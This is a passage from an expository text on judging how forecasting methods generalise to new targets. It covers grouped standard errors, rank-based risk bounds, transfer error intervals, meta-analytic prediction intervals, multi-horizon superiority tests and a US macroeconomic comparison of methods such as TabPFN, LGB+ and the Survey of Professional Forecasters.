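An adopter can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the gains within each target and treating the five averages as the data. BART's averages are 15.5% for GDP growth, 23.3% for unemployment, 1.8% for inflation, 8.8% for stock returns and 3.7% for housing starts. Their standard deviation is 8.9, so the standard error of the overall average is 8.9 ÷ √5 = 4.0. The 95% confidence interval for BART's average gain is −0.4% to 21.6%. Treating the twenty settings as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 5.5% to 15.8%.

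Leaving out one target at a time shows how much the average depends on each target. The table gives average gains in percent, calculated as 1/r − 1.

| Targets included | BART | HNN | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10.6 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Without GDP growth | 9.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Without unemployment | 7.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Without inflation | 12.8 | 14.3 | 3.9 |
| Without stock returns | 11.1 | 14.1 | 5.4 |
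| Without housing starts | 12.4 | 14.0 | 5.5 |

Almost all of DeepAR's average gain comes from unemployment. Removing that target also moves BART ahead of HNN. Removing any single setting would have had a much smaller effect, because three other settings for the same target would have remained.

To bootstrap the average gain, the analyst draws five targets at random with replacement from the original five, takes all four settings of each target drawn, and recalculates the average. DeepAR's average gain is negative in 512 of the 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, or 16%. Resampling individual settings instead would give a negative average only about 3% of the time, because nearly every draw would include some of the unemployment results.

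Five targets are too few for a reliable bootstrap, since no draw can include a kind of failure that none of the five had. Resampling targets also ignores shocks that hit all the targets at once, such as the 2008 financial crisis. To account for these shocks, the analyst needs the errors for each quarter and should resample blocks of consecutive quarters, keeping all five targets together.

### The chance that the next target is the worst

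A simple argument about ranks puts a number on the risk without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution of gains. Suppose that researchers have tested a method on n targets and an adopter is about to use it on one more. If nothing marks any of the n + 1 targets in advance as harder than the others, the worst result is equally likely to fall on each of them. The chance that the adopter's target does worse than all n earlier ones is therefore

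1 ÷ (n + 1)

BART's lowest average gain across the five targets is 1.8%, for inflation, so there would be a 1 in 6 chance that its average gain on a sixth target is lower. By the same argument, there would be a 2 in 6 chance that it is below the second-lowest average, 3.7% for housing starts. With nineteen targets, the chance of a new worst result would fall to 1 in 20.

Counting settings instead of targets would give 1 in 21. That might be about right for another variation on the same five targets, such as a forecast of US unemployment three quarters ahead, but not for a new target such as wages in Chile.

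The argument puts no limit on how much worse the new result could be. The 1 in 6 is an average over all the sets of five targets that researchers might have picked. The chance of a result worse than all five is lower if one of them was a disaster and higher if all of them were easy.

The argument assumes that the n + 1 results are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same whatever order the targets come in. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are some correlated results, such as gains that all shrink together in a recession.

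To check whether the six targets are exchangeable, an adopter can imagine them with their names removed and ask whether an expert could still pick out the adopter's. An expert easily could if that target had a much shorter history, bigger swings, or monthly data where the others are quarterly. Exchangeability also fails if the inventors kept changing the method until it worked on their five targets, because it would then do better on those than on a new one. A change in economic policy can break exchangeability too, even when the target is the same.

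### Transfer error

The rank argument suits a method that the adopter will refit on their own data. Pretrained time-series models and equations estimated on another country's data come already fitted. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, developed a way to estimate how badly such models can fail. They divide the data into domains, such as different groups of people, and fit a model on one or more of them. The model's transfer error is its average loss on a domain it was not fitted on.

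Some domains are hard for any model to predict, so Andrews and colleagues also use two ratios. Normalised transfer error divides the transfer error by the lowest error that any model in the comparison achieves when fitted to the new domain. Transfer deterioration divides the transfer error by the same model's error when refitted to the new domain, which measures how much refitting would help. A model that predicts equally badly everywhere also has a deterioration close to 1.

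To forecast the error in an unseen domain, they take n observed domains, fit the model on r of them, test it on another, and repeat this for every possible choice. With 44 domains and r = 1, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors are the ends of the forecast interval. If q is the upper percentile written as a fraction, the probability that the interval contains the error in the new domain is at least

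2q × (n − r) ÷ (n + 1) − 1

For q = 0.95, n = 44 and r = 1, the guarantee is 81%. It is below 90% because the new domain is missing from the calculation. All 45 domains would give 45 × 44 = 1,980 errors, but the 88 that involve the new domain are unknown. The guarantee must hold even if all 88 lie outside the interval.

The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but it requires the domains to be independent draws from the same population, or at least exchangeable. It is also weak when there are few domains. With five domains, even the full range from the smallest to the largest observed error is only guaranteed to contain the new one with a probability of 4/6, or 67%. Reaching 95% takes 39 domains.

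Andrews and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which people gave certainty equivalents for gambles with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money a person considers as good as the gamble. The data came from 44 groups of subjects in 14 papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group. The researchers compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression. Expected utility theory has one parameter here, for aversion to risk. Cumulative prospect theory has up to four, and allows people to treat gains and losses differently and to misjudge probabilities.

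When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times. They then fitted each model on one group and tested it on another. The table gives the 81% forecast intervals.

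| Model | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends are almost identical, so the machine-learning methods sometimes carried over very well. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs of groups. But its bad cases were much worse than prospect theory's, and in one pair its error was nearly 33 times as large. Expected utility was the least accurate model within groups, yet it had the lowest upper end.

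The main reason seems to be that different papers used different gambles. Suppose a model is fitted on a single gamble, an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. A decision tree fitted to this will predict $3 for every gamble. If a new group values a gamble with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10 at $11, the tree's prediction is $8 too low, while the expected utility model's is within about 20 cents. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on thirty groups of people from one paper who had faced nearly identical gambles, and the transfer errors of the four models were indistinguishable.

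This suggests that an adopter should compare the range of the predictors in the fitting data and in their own data. If the ranges differ a lot, a flexible method's accuracy on its original data is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new data. Fitting on more domains also helps. The random forest's interval became considerably narrower with three groups instead of one.

Thirty of the groups come from one paper, so their results may also be dependent. Andrews and colleagues repeated the main analysis with each paper as one domain, which left 14 domains. The economic models still carried over better, but the guarantee for the same percentiles fell from 81% to 65%. Treating each group as a domain is appropriate for predicting results in another group, possibly from a paper already in the data, while treating each paper as a domain is appropriate for predicting results in a new paper.

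Andrews and colleagues also allow for a new domain that comes from a different population. Their example of why this matters is an energy-saving programme whose trial sites had characteristics linked to how well it worked. Let Γ limit the mismatch, so that any kind of domain is at most Γ times more or less common among the adopter's problems than among the tested ones. For a method that the adopter refits, the same reasoning limits the chance of a new worst result to

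Γ² ÷ (n + Γ²)

If Γ is 1, this equals the 1 ÷ (n + 1) from the rank argument. If Γ is 2, it rises to 44% with five targets and 17% with nineteen. Nobody can know Γ exactly, but trying a few values shows how much the reassurance from past targets depends on the new target being similar to them.

Most users of forecasting methods care more about how a method compares with a benchmark than about its raw error. The interval works for this comparison too, because the guarantee covers any quantity calculated from the fitting and test domains, including the ratio of two methods' errors.

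### Prediction intervals from meta-analysis

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine trials of one treatment from different hospitals. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies between trials, usually following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Readers often confuse its two intervals. The confidence interval shows how precisely the trials estimate μ, while the prediction interval gives a likely range for the true effect in one new trial.

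Suppose that a forecasting method has an average gain of 6% over ten independent targets. The gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, and because each evaluation period is short, each gain has a standard error of 3 points. Part of the variation is therefore noise:

τ² = 5² − 3² = 16, so τ = 4

The standard error of the average is 5 ÷ √10 = 1.6. With a multiplier of 2.26 for ten targets, the 95% intervals are:

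Confidence interval: 6 ± 2.26 × 1.6, or 2.4% to 9.6%

Prediction interval: 6 ± 2.26 × √(4² + 1.6²), or −3.7% to 15.7%

The method's average gain is almost certainly positive, but there is about a 1 in 10 chance that its true gain on a new target is negative. The gain measured in an adopter's own test would vary even more than the true gain, because the test adds noise.

With forty targets instead of ten, the confidence interval narrows to between 4.4% and 7.6%, but the prediction interval only shrinks to between −2.2% and 14.2%, because testing more targets cannot remove the real differences between them. A paper that reports only the confidence interval can make a method look safer than it is for a single use.

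The same calculation for BART's five target averages gives a prediction interval from −16% to 38%. None of the five averages is negative, but the interval extends below zero because five targets provide little information about performance on another.

Unlike the rank argument and the transfer intervals, this calculation assumes a normal distribution. Andrews and colleagues draw the same contrast between their intervals and those from parametric models of how effects vary. The assumption is especially doubtful for forecast gains, because losses can be far larger than gains. If a method fails disastrously on one target in fifty, a sample of ten targets will include no such failure 82% of the time, and the estimate of τ will then be too small. Using log gains makes the distribution less lopsided but doesn't correct for failures missing from the sample.

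### Tests of superiority at every horizon

A method can also fail at the horizon an adopter needs even if its published average across horizons is good. Testing each horizon separately, however, gives erratic results. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, used 170 monthly US economic series to compare iterated forecasts, which apply a one-month-ahead equation repeatedly, with direct forecasts, which use a separate equation for each horizon. In one version of the comparison, a Diebold-Mariano test favoured iterated forecasts for almost 50% of the series at 19 months ahead, but for closer to 30% at 20 months. The true difference between the methods is unlikely to change that much from one horizon to the next.

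Quaedvlieg proposed testing all the horizons together and defined two kinds of superiority. A method has average superiority if its expected gain, averaged over the horizons, is positive, and uniform superiority if its expected gain is positive at every horizon. Uniform superiority implies average superiority, but a method with average superiority may still have a negative expected gain at some horizons.

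The average test is a Diebold-Mariano test on the average gain across horizons in each period. The adopter can give more weight to the horizons that matter most to them. Iterated forecasts were better by this test, on average over horizons of 2 to 24 months, for 50% to 70% of the 170 series.

The uniform test uses the smallest Diebold-Mariano statistic across the horizons. Quaedvlieg estimated by bootstrap how low this minimum would fall by chance if the two methods were equally good at every horizon, and set the significance threshold accordingly. With many horizons the threshold can be negative. In one series, iterated forecasts did worse at 24 months but still passed the test for being uniformly better.

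Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, showed that this threshold is too lenient. A method also lacks uniform superiority if it is much better at nine horizons and no better at the tenth. The minimum then almost always comes from the tenth horizon, but the threshold is designed for a method that is no better at any of the ten. If the ten statistics were independent, the 5% threshold would be about −0.65, and the method that is better at nine horizons would wrongly pass 74% of the time. Real statistics are correlated across horizons, which reduces the problem, but Monschang and colleagues still found severe errors in simulations with correlated horizons.

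They correct the threshold to 1.645, the usual one-sided value at the 5% level, so a method has to pass the ordinary test at every horizon separately. When they applied this threshold to four of Quaedvlieg's series, the only significant results left were for the two-month horizon in two of the series. Their criticism does not affect the average test. The final version of their article appeared in 2026 in the same journal as Quaedvlieg's.

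A significant uniform result is good evidence that the method is better at each tested horizon, but not that it is better in every period or at longer horizons. Failing the test is much weaker evidence against the method. If a method is truly better at all five horizons tested and has an independent 80% chance of passing at each, it will pass at all five only 33% of the time.

Quaedvlieg's framework also excludes forecasts from models fitted on an expanding window, as Goulet Coulombe's were for US growth, inflation, unemployment and housing. An adopter who wants to use these tests should therefore refit the method on a window of fixed length. Adding horizons does not replace a longer evaluation period, because errors at neighbouring horizons are closely related.

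### Tests across many series

The same distinction between average and uniform superiority applies to a panel, a set of series observed over the same dates. The simplest approach is to test each series and count the significant results. Quaedvlieg's comparison used one-sided tests at the 2.5% level, so chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction among the 170 series. The 50–70% in favour of iterated forecasts is far more than that. A smaller excess would be harder to interpret, because related series, such as several interest rates, tend to produce chance results together.

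The analyst tests the average gain over the whole panel by averaging the gains across series at each date and running a Diebold-Mariano test on the resulting sequence. This accounts for shocks that affect many series at once, because they remain in the average for that date. It also avoids overstating the evidence from a large panel. A retailer with 5,000 products and 24 months of forecasts would test 24 monthly averages instead of treating all 120,000 gains as independent.

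A significant result means the method would probably reduce the retailer's total error if used for all the products, provided the next months resemble the last 24. It is much weaker evidence about a single product, since the method could do worse on 2,000 of the 5,000 and still pass the test easily. A buyer responsible for one critical spare part would learn more from the spread of gains among similar parts.

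## Finding where a method breaks, a US macroeconomic example

The paper with the BART and HNN scores also contains a new quarterly forecasting exercise for the United States. In the appendix, Goulet Coulombe lists each method's gain for every target, horizon and period, so readers can see where each method fails, which they couldn't see from a single ratio.

The four targets are GDP growth, the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation and growth in housing starts (the number of new homes that builders begin). The forecasts are for one, two and four quarters ahead, and the benchmark is an autoregression on the target's last four values. Goulet Coulombe re-estimated the models every two years on all the data from 1961 up to that point. The predictors come from a public database of US quarterly series, with four past values and three moving averages of each.

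The earlier evaluation period runs from 2007Q2 to 2019Q4, which is 51 quarters. The paper's text and tables give different dates for the later period. The text gives 2021Q1–2024Q2, while the tables give 2022Q1–2025Q1 (13 quarters) for GDP and unemployment and 2021Q1–2025Q1 (17 quarters) for inflation and housing starts. This section uses the figures and dates from the tables.

Leaving 2021 out of the GDP test probably matters a lot. In the older exercise, the ordinary neural network's error for GDP growth four quarters ahead was 46% above the benchmark's when the test included 2021 and 2022. Here, an ordinary network's RMSE for the same target and horizon is 40% below the benchmark's over 2022–2025. The networks and predictors also differ, but both exercises use an autoregression on four past values as the benchmark for point forecasts, and the different test dates seem the most likely explanation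 for the gap.

Ten methods appear in all 24 settings: the factor model, ridge regression, kernel ridge regression, a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network, TabPFN, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and two hybrids of boosted trees and linear regression. One hybrid, LGB+, chooses either a tree or a linear correction at each step, whichever does better on left-out data. The other alternates between them in a fixed pattern. HNN appears only for inflation.

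### Changing one choice at a time

The table shows, for four of the methods, the percentage of the benchmark's squared error that the method removed. A loss of 100% means that the squared error was twice the benchmark's, which makes the RMSE 41% larger.

| Target and horizon | Kernel ridge, to 2019 | Kernel ridge, later | LGB+, to 2019 | LGB+, later | Survey, to 2019 | Survey, later | TabPFN, to 2019 | TabPFN, later |
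|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter | 29 | −23 | 17 | −14 | 19 | −45 | 20 | −3 |
| GDP growth, 2 quarters | −9 | −32 | −22 | −37 | 13 | −73 | 3 | −14 |
| GDP growth, 4 quarters | 11 | 56 | −9 | 62 | 14 | 43 | 16 | 71 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | −67 | −864 | 55 | −94 | −14 | −31 | 29 | 18 |
| Unemployment, 2 quarters | −74 | −556 | 50 | −186 | 13 | 16 | 25 | −31 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | −69 | −301 | 25 | −142 | 16 | 76 | 48 | 40 |
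| Inflation, 1 quarter | −5 | 12 | 19 | −7 | 25 | −154 | −5 | −24 |
| Inflation, 2 quarters | 11 | 51 | 17 | −5 | 42 | −67 | 10 | 17 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 22 | 42 | 18 | −40 | 36 | 0 | −26 | 8 |
| Housing starts, 1 quarter | −12 | 12 | 6 | 8 | −4 | 30 | −6 | −19 |
| Housing starts, 2 quarters | −4 | 4 | −9 | −28 | −6 | 2 | −5 | 7 |
| Housing starts, 4 quarters | 4 | 1 | −10 | −62 | −8 | −31 | 4 | −23 |

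Kernel ridge regression reduced squared error by 29% for GDP growth one quarter ahead in the earlier period (top left cell), the best result of any method there. Its Sortino ratio over the 51 quarters was 2.85, against 1.80 for the Survey. In the later period, the gain for GDP growth became a loss of 23%. For unemployment in the earlier period, the method had a loss of 67%.

Changing both the target and the period gives a squared error 9.6 times the benchmark's, more than three times what the separate changes would imply. Changing only the target multiplied the error ratio by about 2.4, and changing only the period multiplied it by about 1.7. Together, these would imply a squared error 2.9 times the benchmark's.

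Kernel ridge regression lost in all six unemployment settings, but in the other eighteen it gained 9% on average, with a worst loss of 32%. TabPFN was the only other method with a positive average in those eighteen, at 2%. The problem is therefore specific to unemployment, and a forecaster who needs only inflation could reasonably ignore it.

The loss also needs to be converted into percentage points. US unemployment stayed between about 3.5% and 4.2% from 2022 to early 2025, so an autoregression that predicted little change would have made very small errors. Kernel ridge regression's squared error was 9.6 times as large, so its RMSE was 3.1 times as large. If the autoregression typically missed by 0.1 percentage points, kernel ridge regression missed by about 0.3. That is clearly worse, but it might make little difference to a central bank. A loss of 73% on GDP growth could well do more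 harm.

LGB+ failed on the same target, but only after the pandemic. Before the pandemic, it reduced the squared error for unemployment by 55% one quarter ahead and 50% two quarters ahead, the best results in the pool. Its Sortino ratio at two quarters was 11.0, which means that it had almost no bad quarters. After the pandemic, it increased the squared error by 94% and 186% at the same horizons. The Sortino ratio did not predict this failure, even though the 51 quarters used to calculate it included the 2008 financial crisis.

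Other methods had the same problem. The random forest's worst result in the earlier period was a loss of 6%, the mildest of the ten, and Goulet Coulombe says random forests are rarely prone to utter failure. In the later period it lost 256% on unemployment two quarters ahead, and ordinary boosted trees lost 749%.

### Average and worst gains over all 24 settings

| Method | Average gain, to 2019 | Average gain, later | Average gain, all 24 | Settings lost | Worst gain | Where, all in the later period |
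|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 9 | 4 | 7 | 10 | −31 | Unemployment, 2 quarters |
| Ridge regression | 2 | −6 | −2 | 11 | −107 | Inflation, 1 quarter |
| Survey | 12 | −20 | −4 | 10 | −154 | Inflation, 1 quarter |
| LGB+, alternating | 8 | −35 | −14 | 14 | −111 | Housing starts, 4 quarters |
| LGB+ | 13 | −45 | −16 | 14 | −186 | Unemployment, 2 quarters |
| Neural network | 6 | −39 | −17 | 14 | −100 | Unemployment, 1 quarter |
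| Random forest | 11 | −50 | −20 | 11 | −256 | Unemployment, 2 quarters |
| Boosted trees | 3 | −124 | −60 | 17 | −749 | Unemployment, 2 quarters |
| Kernel ridge | −14 | −133 | −73 | 12 | −864 | Unemployment, 1 quarter |
| Factor model | −38 | −182 | −110 | 22 | −487 | Housing starts, 1 quarter |

Eight of the ten methods beat the autoregression on average before the pandemic, but only TabPFN did afterwards. Every method's worst setting is in the later period.

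In *LGB+* (2026), a companion paper that adds industrial production and an interest-rate gap to the targets, Goulet Coulombe observes that most models that did well before the pandemic struggled after it, and vice versa. The averages above partly support this. The factor model and kernel ridge regression were the two worst methods in both periods. Among the other eight, the correlation between a method's ranks in the two periods is −0.07, which is practically zero. Someone choosing a method at the end of 2019 could have used the earlier results to rule out the two worst, but not to choose among the rest.

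Such summaries also depend on which settings they include. Over the ten settings that cover the three GDP horizons and the two shorter unemployment horizons in both periods, TabPFN averages +13% with a worst loss of 31%, and ridge regression averages +7% with a worst loss of 30%. The other eight methods have negative averages, including the Survey, which averages about −5% with a worst loss of 73%.

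Adding unemployment four quarters ahead raises the Survey to +4%, because it removed 76% of the squared error on that target in the later period. Adding inflation and housing starts lowers the Survey back to −4% and moves ridge regression from clearly positive to slightly negative. After 2021, ridge regression lost 107%, 53% and 59% on inflation at the three horizons, which could not have been predicted from its steady results on GDP.

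Chi and colleagues forecast unemployment one month ahead and found that shrinking the coefficients was essential, while allowing non-linear relationships improved accuracy only a little. This fits the contrast between the two ridge methods. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients without allowing any non-linearity, and its worst unemployment result here was a loss of 30%.

### The Survey's record

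Goulet Coulombe concludes that the Survey is hard to beat because it rarely fails badly, even though some methods are more accurate on average. The 2007–2019 results support this. The Survey's average gain was 12%, and its worst loss, for unemployment one quarter ahead, was 14%. It was the only method that beat the autoregression in absolute errors in all twelve settings.

In the later period the Survey lost in six of twelve settings, each time by at least 31%. The paper discusses GDP and unemployment mainly for the earlier period and puts the later results for those targets in the appendix. So its conclusion describes the Survey's record up to 2019 better than its record since.

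How much weight should the later period get? It is short, and its quarters are not independent. For inflation one quarter ahead, the correlation between the Survey's gain in one quarter and the next was 0.82. If that correlation fades steadily with distance, the 17 quarters hold about as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

17 × (1 − 0.82) ÷ (1 + 0.82) = 1.7

The 154% loss therefore comes almost entirely from a single event, the inflation surge, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic of −1.19 is not significant. Weighting each period equally gives that event a lot of influence. Weighting periods by their number of quarters raises the Survey's average over all settings from −4% to about +5%, second only to TabPFN's 8%.

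For an adopter, though, a surge in inflation is the kind of event that matters, and its happening only once is not a good reason to leave it out.

The benchmark's strength explains another part of the result. Goulet Coulombe points out that an autoregression fitted on data going back through the 1970s treats inflation as very persistent, which was the right assumption in 2021 and 2022. Another sign that the benchmark was unusually good is that, in the later period, nine of the ten methods lost to it on GDP growth and on unemployment, in each case at both one and two quarters ahead. The exceptions were ridge regression for GDP growth at both horizons, TabPFN for unemployment one quarter ahead, and the Survey for unemployment two quarters ahead.

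At four quarters the benchmark erred the other way, and nine of the ten methods beat it on GDP growth. The random forest's squared error was 57% lower than the autoregression's, but its absolute error was only 6% lower, so most of its gain must come from a few very large misses by the autoregression. A likely cause is that a forecast for early 2022 made a year earlier uses growth rates from 2020 as inputs. The large gains in that row therefore reflect the benchmark's errors more than the methods' accuracy.

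However, a strong benchmark can't explain the Survey's inflation record, because all the methods in a setting are compared with the same benchmark, so it doesn't affect their order. For inflation one quarter ahead after 2021, the Survey had the largest squared error of the eleven methods, 2.7 times HNN's and twice TabPFN's. Four quarters ahead, it ranked third.

The table below compares the three steadiest methods under different ways of averaging the 24 gains, including the average log gain, which ranks the methods the same way whatever the benchmark.

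| | TabPFN | Survey | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, squared error (%) | 7 | −4 | −2 |
| The same, weighted by number of quarters (%) | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Average log gain, RMSE | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Average gain, absolute error (%) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Worst gain, squared error (%) | −31 | −154 | −107 |
| Worst gain, absolute error (%) | −22 | −36 | −18 |

The Survey beats ridge regression on every average except the plain one, and narrowly beats TabPFN on absolute error. The other seven methods have negative averages on both the log gain and the absolute error. The Survey ranks low on the plain average because of a few very large misses, which squaring magnifies. Goulet Coulombe is right that the Survey is hard to beat, but wrong to base this on an absence of severe failures. Someone who wanted to avoid large misses would have done better with TabPFN.

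The comparison may also be a little unfair to the Survey. Its panellists had only the figures available at the time, and official statistics are often revised later. *MACROCAST* (2026), a test of pretrained models on US data, deals with this by re-estimating its benchmark on each past version of the data. The description of the quarterly exercise includes no such step. If the models learned from revised figures, they had slightly better information than anyone had then.

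### Inflation and housing starts

Before the pandemic, the Survey was the best method for inflation at every horizon, reducing squared error by 25%, 42% and 36%. HNN was second best at one and four quarters. It forecasts inflation by adding up four parts, for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, economic slack and commodity prices, and is a different network from the HNN that produced the density forecasts.

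After 2021, HNN gained 7% one quarter ahead and 12% two quarters ahead, but lost 53% four quarters ahead. In a passage about the one-quarter horizon, Goulet Coulombe writes that HNN was the only model to keep a positive average gain in that period. However, the appendix shows a larger gain of 12% for kernel ridge regression at that horizon. Kernel ridge regression also gained 51% two quarters ahead and 42% four quarters ahead, the best results in the pool.

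HNN had by far the highest Edge Ratio one quarter ahead, 1.83, so it was clearly the best method in some quarters. But its Diebold-Mariano statistic was only 0.18, and a gain of 7% over 17 quarters is hard to distinguish from luck. Kernel ridge regression, the worst method for unemployment, was the best for inflation, averaging +22% over all six settings. HNN averaged +7%, LGB+ about zero, and every other method was negative.

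No method had much of an advantage in forecasting housing starts before the pandemic. The largest gain in any of the three settings was 6%, for LGB+ one quarter ahead. At that horizon, eight of the ten methods beat the autoregression on absolute error, but only LGB+ clearly beat it on squared error. Most of the methods were usually slightly more accurate than the autoregression but made a few larger errors.

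For housing in the later period, the results depended on the horizon. The alternating version of LGB+ gained 31% one quarter ahead but lost 33% at two quarters and 111% at four. The Survey gained 30% at one quarter and 2% at two, but lost 31% at four. Its one-quarter gain was also much steadier than that of the alternating LGB+, with a Sortino ratio of 2.13 against 0.95. Someone who read only the one-quarter results would have judged both methods good, though both failed a year ahead.

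### TabPFN

TabPFN takes the fitting data as part of its input and returns forecasts without further training. It was trained only on artificial tables, so its training data can't have included the outcomes it forecasts, which is a common worry with models trained on text or data from the internet.

The method's average gain was 22% for unemployment, 16% for GDP growth, −3% for inflation and −7% for housing starts. Leaving out unemployment cuts the overall average from 7% to 2%. The evidence therefore supports using the method for unemployment and GDP growth, but not for inflation and housing starts, where it lost in 7 of the 12 settings. Its losses were small, however, and the worst in squared error was about a third of the neural network's worst loss of 100%, the next mildest.

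An adopter repeating the result needs to know which release of TabPFN to use, but Goulet Coulombe cites only the 2022 paper. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), that release could only sort cases into categories and was built for at most 100 predictors. Version 2 could also forecast numbers and was meant for up to 500 predictors, and version 2.5 raised the limit to 2,000. The quarterly exercise has roughly 1,700 predictors (seven versions of each of about 250 series), so it either ran version 2.5 or later, exceeded the recommended limit, or used fewer predictors for TabPFN. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) uses the newer versions 3 and 3.5. These may well forecast better, but the results above do not automatically apply to them.

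### Direct and iterated forecasts

The exercise uses only direct models, with a separate one for each horizon. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call this standard practice in machine learning. Anyone applying a method to a new horizon has to choose between a direct forecast and an iterated one, which applies a one-period model repeatedly.

An iterated forecast makes fuller use of the data if the one-step model is right, but it repeats any mistake in that model at every step. Suppose a series follows

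yₜ = 0.5 yₜ₋₁ + 0.3 yₜ₋₂ + noise

and a forecaster wrongly uses only one past value. With plenty of data, the one-step coefficient comes out at 0.71, so the iterated forecast two steps ahead is 0.71² = 0.51 times the latest value. The direct regression finds the best coefficient for that horizon, 0.66. The iterated forecast's squared error is about 4% larger. With little data, however, the direct regression estimates its coefficient less precisely and may lose more than it gains.

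Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) tested which effect is larger in practice in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*. They used 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, and their forecasts for most series start in 1979. The table gives the direct forecast's mean squared error divided by the iterated forecast's, averaged over series, so values above 1 favour iteration.

| Series and number of past values used | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
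|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 price, wage and money series, 4 values | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 price, wage and money series, 12 values | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 135 other series, 4 values | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 135 other series, 12 values | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Iterated forecasts were usually better than direct ones, especially at long horizons, but the average differences were small. The exception was models of prices, wages and money that used only four past values. These series depend on the distant past, so a short one-step model makes errors that iteration repeats. Using twelve past values removed the problem.

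Either method can do much worse on some series than the averages suggest. At 24 months, direct forecasts with four past values had squared errors at least 23% larger than iterated forecasts in the tenth of all 170 series where they did worst. At 12 months, their squared errors were at least 43% smaller in the tenth of price series where they did best. An iterated forecast with many past values avoids most of both risks. Marcellino and colleagues found that choosing the number of past values, up to twelve, by a standard statistical criterion (AIC) gave the lowest or nearly the lowest average error at every horizon.

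Later work has mostly refined this result. In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann returned to the same 170 series and found that adding a few common factors improved many forecasts, mainly at short horizons. Their theory and simulations favour iteration in small samples and at long horizons, and direct forecasts when the model leaves out important dynamics. In *An empirical investigation of direct and iterated multistep conditional forecasts*, McCracken and McGillicuddy (2019) extended the comparison to forecasts that assume a future path for another variable, such as an interest rate. Quaedvlieg's tests, described earlier, also favoured iteration for most series.

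The preference for iteration persists in other fields. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses iterated forecasts from its five traditional models of the size of market swings, on the grounds that these are normally more accurate unless the model is badly wrong.

These studies cover linear models with one or a few series, so they provide little evidence on whether the random forest would have done better with iterated forecasts. Iterating a random forest with 1,700 predictors would require a forecast of every predictor, which is one reason machine-learning studies use direct forecasts.

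If the quarterly exercise's benchmark autoregression was also direct, an iterated one might have had about 3% lower squared error a year ahead for GDP growth or unemployment, judging by the twelve-month column. TabPFN's 16% gain for GDP growth at that horizon before the pandemic would then shrink to about 13%. The same correction would barely change a loss of 142% or a gain of 71%.

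## Which single methods have held up across settings

The US exercise tested its methods on only four targets. Forecasting competitions test methods on thousands of series, so one unusual target affects their results much less.

### The M competitions

The best-known forecasting competitions are the M competitions, which the researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982 with 1,001 series. The organisers hold back the latest values of each series, entrants forecast them, and all entries are scored the same way. Makridakis and Hibon (2000) reported in *The M3-Competition* that complicated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and Theta, a very simple method, won that contest. They also found that the ranking of methods changed with the horizon and the error measure.

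M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, weakened the case for simple methods. The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. The runner-up, FFORMA, weights several standard methods according to features of each series, such as how seasonal it is. The contest ranked entries by overall weighted average (OWA), the mean of a method's MASE and SMAPE after each is divided by the score of a benchmark, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, rescored the entries on 1,000 of the monthly series. FFORMA's OWA was 17% below the benchmark's, the winner's was 15% below and Theta's was 7% below.

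Goulet Coulombe calculated gains separately for each of the 48,000 monthly series. The table gives the results for two standard methods and three leading entries, two of which the published table identifies only by number.

| Method | Average gain, MASE (%) | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Average gain, OWA (%) | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 11.6 | 71.3 | 0.16 | 15.7 | 42.3 | 0.37 |
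| Entry 245 | 10.7 | 71.2 | 0.15 | 16.4 | 46.8 | 0.35 |
| Entry 237 | 9.5 | 73.4 | 0.13 | 18.7 | 44.6 | 0.42 |
| ARIMA | 7.0 | 75.6 | 0.09 | 8.2 | 59.0 | 0.14 |
| ETS | 5.2 | 77.4 | 0.07 | 10.8 | 57.2 | 0.19 |

Methods with a high average gain mostly also did well after adjusting for risk. On MASE, the fifteen methods in the published table rank the same by average gain and by Sharpe ratio, apart from ties. The Sharpe ratio divides the average gain by its standard deviation, which is between 71 and 78 points for all fifteen methods, so the two measures give nearly the same order. The standard deviations are probably so similar because every method's gain on a series depends on how well the naive forecast happened to do on that series.

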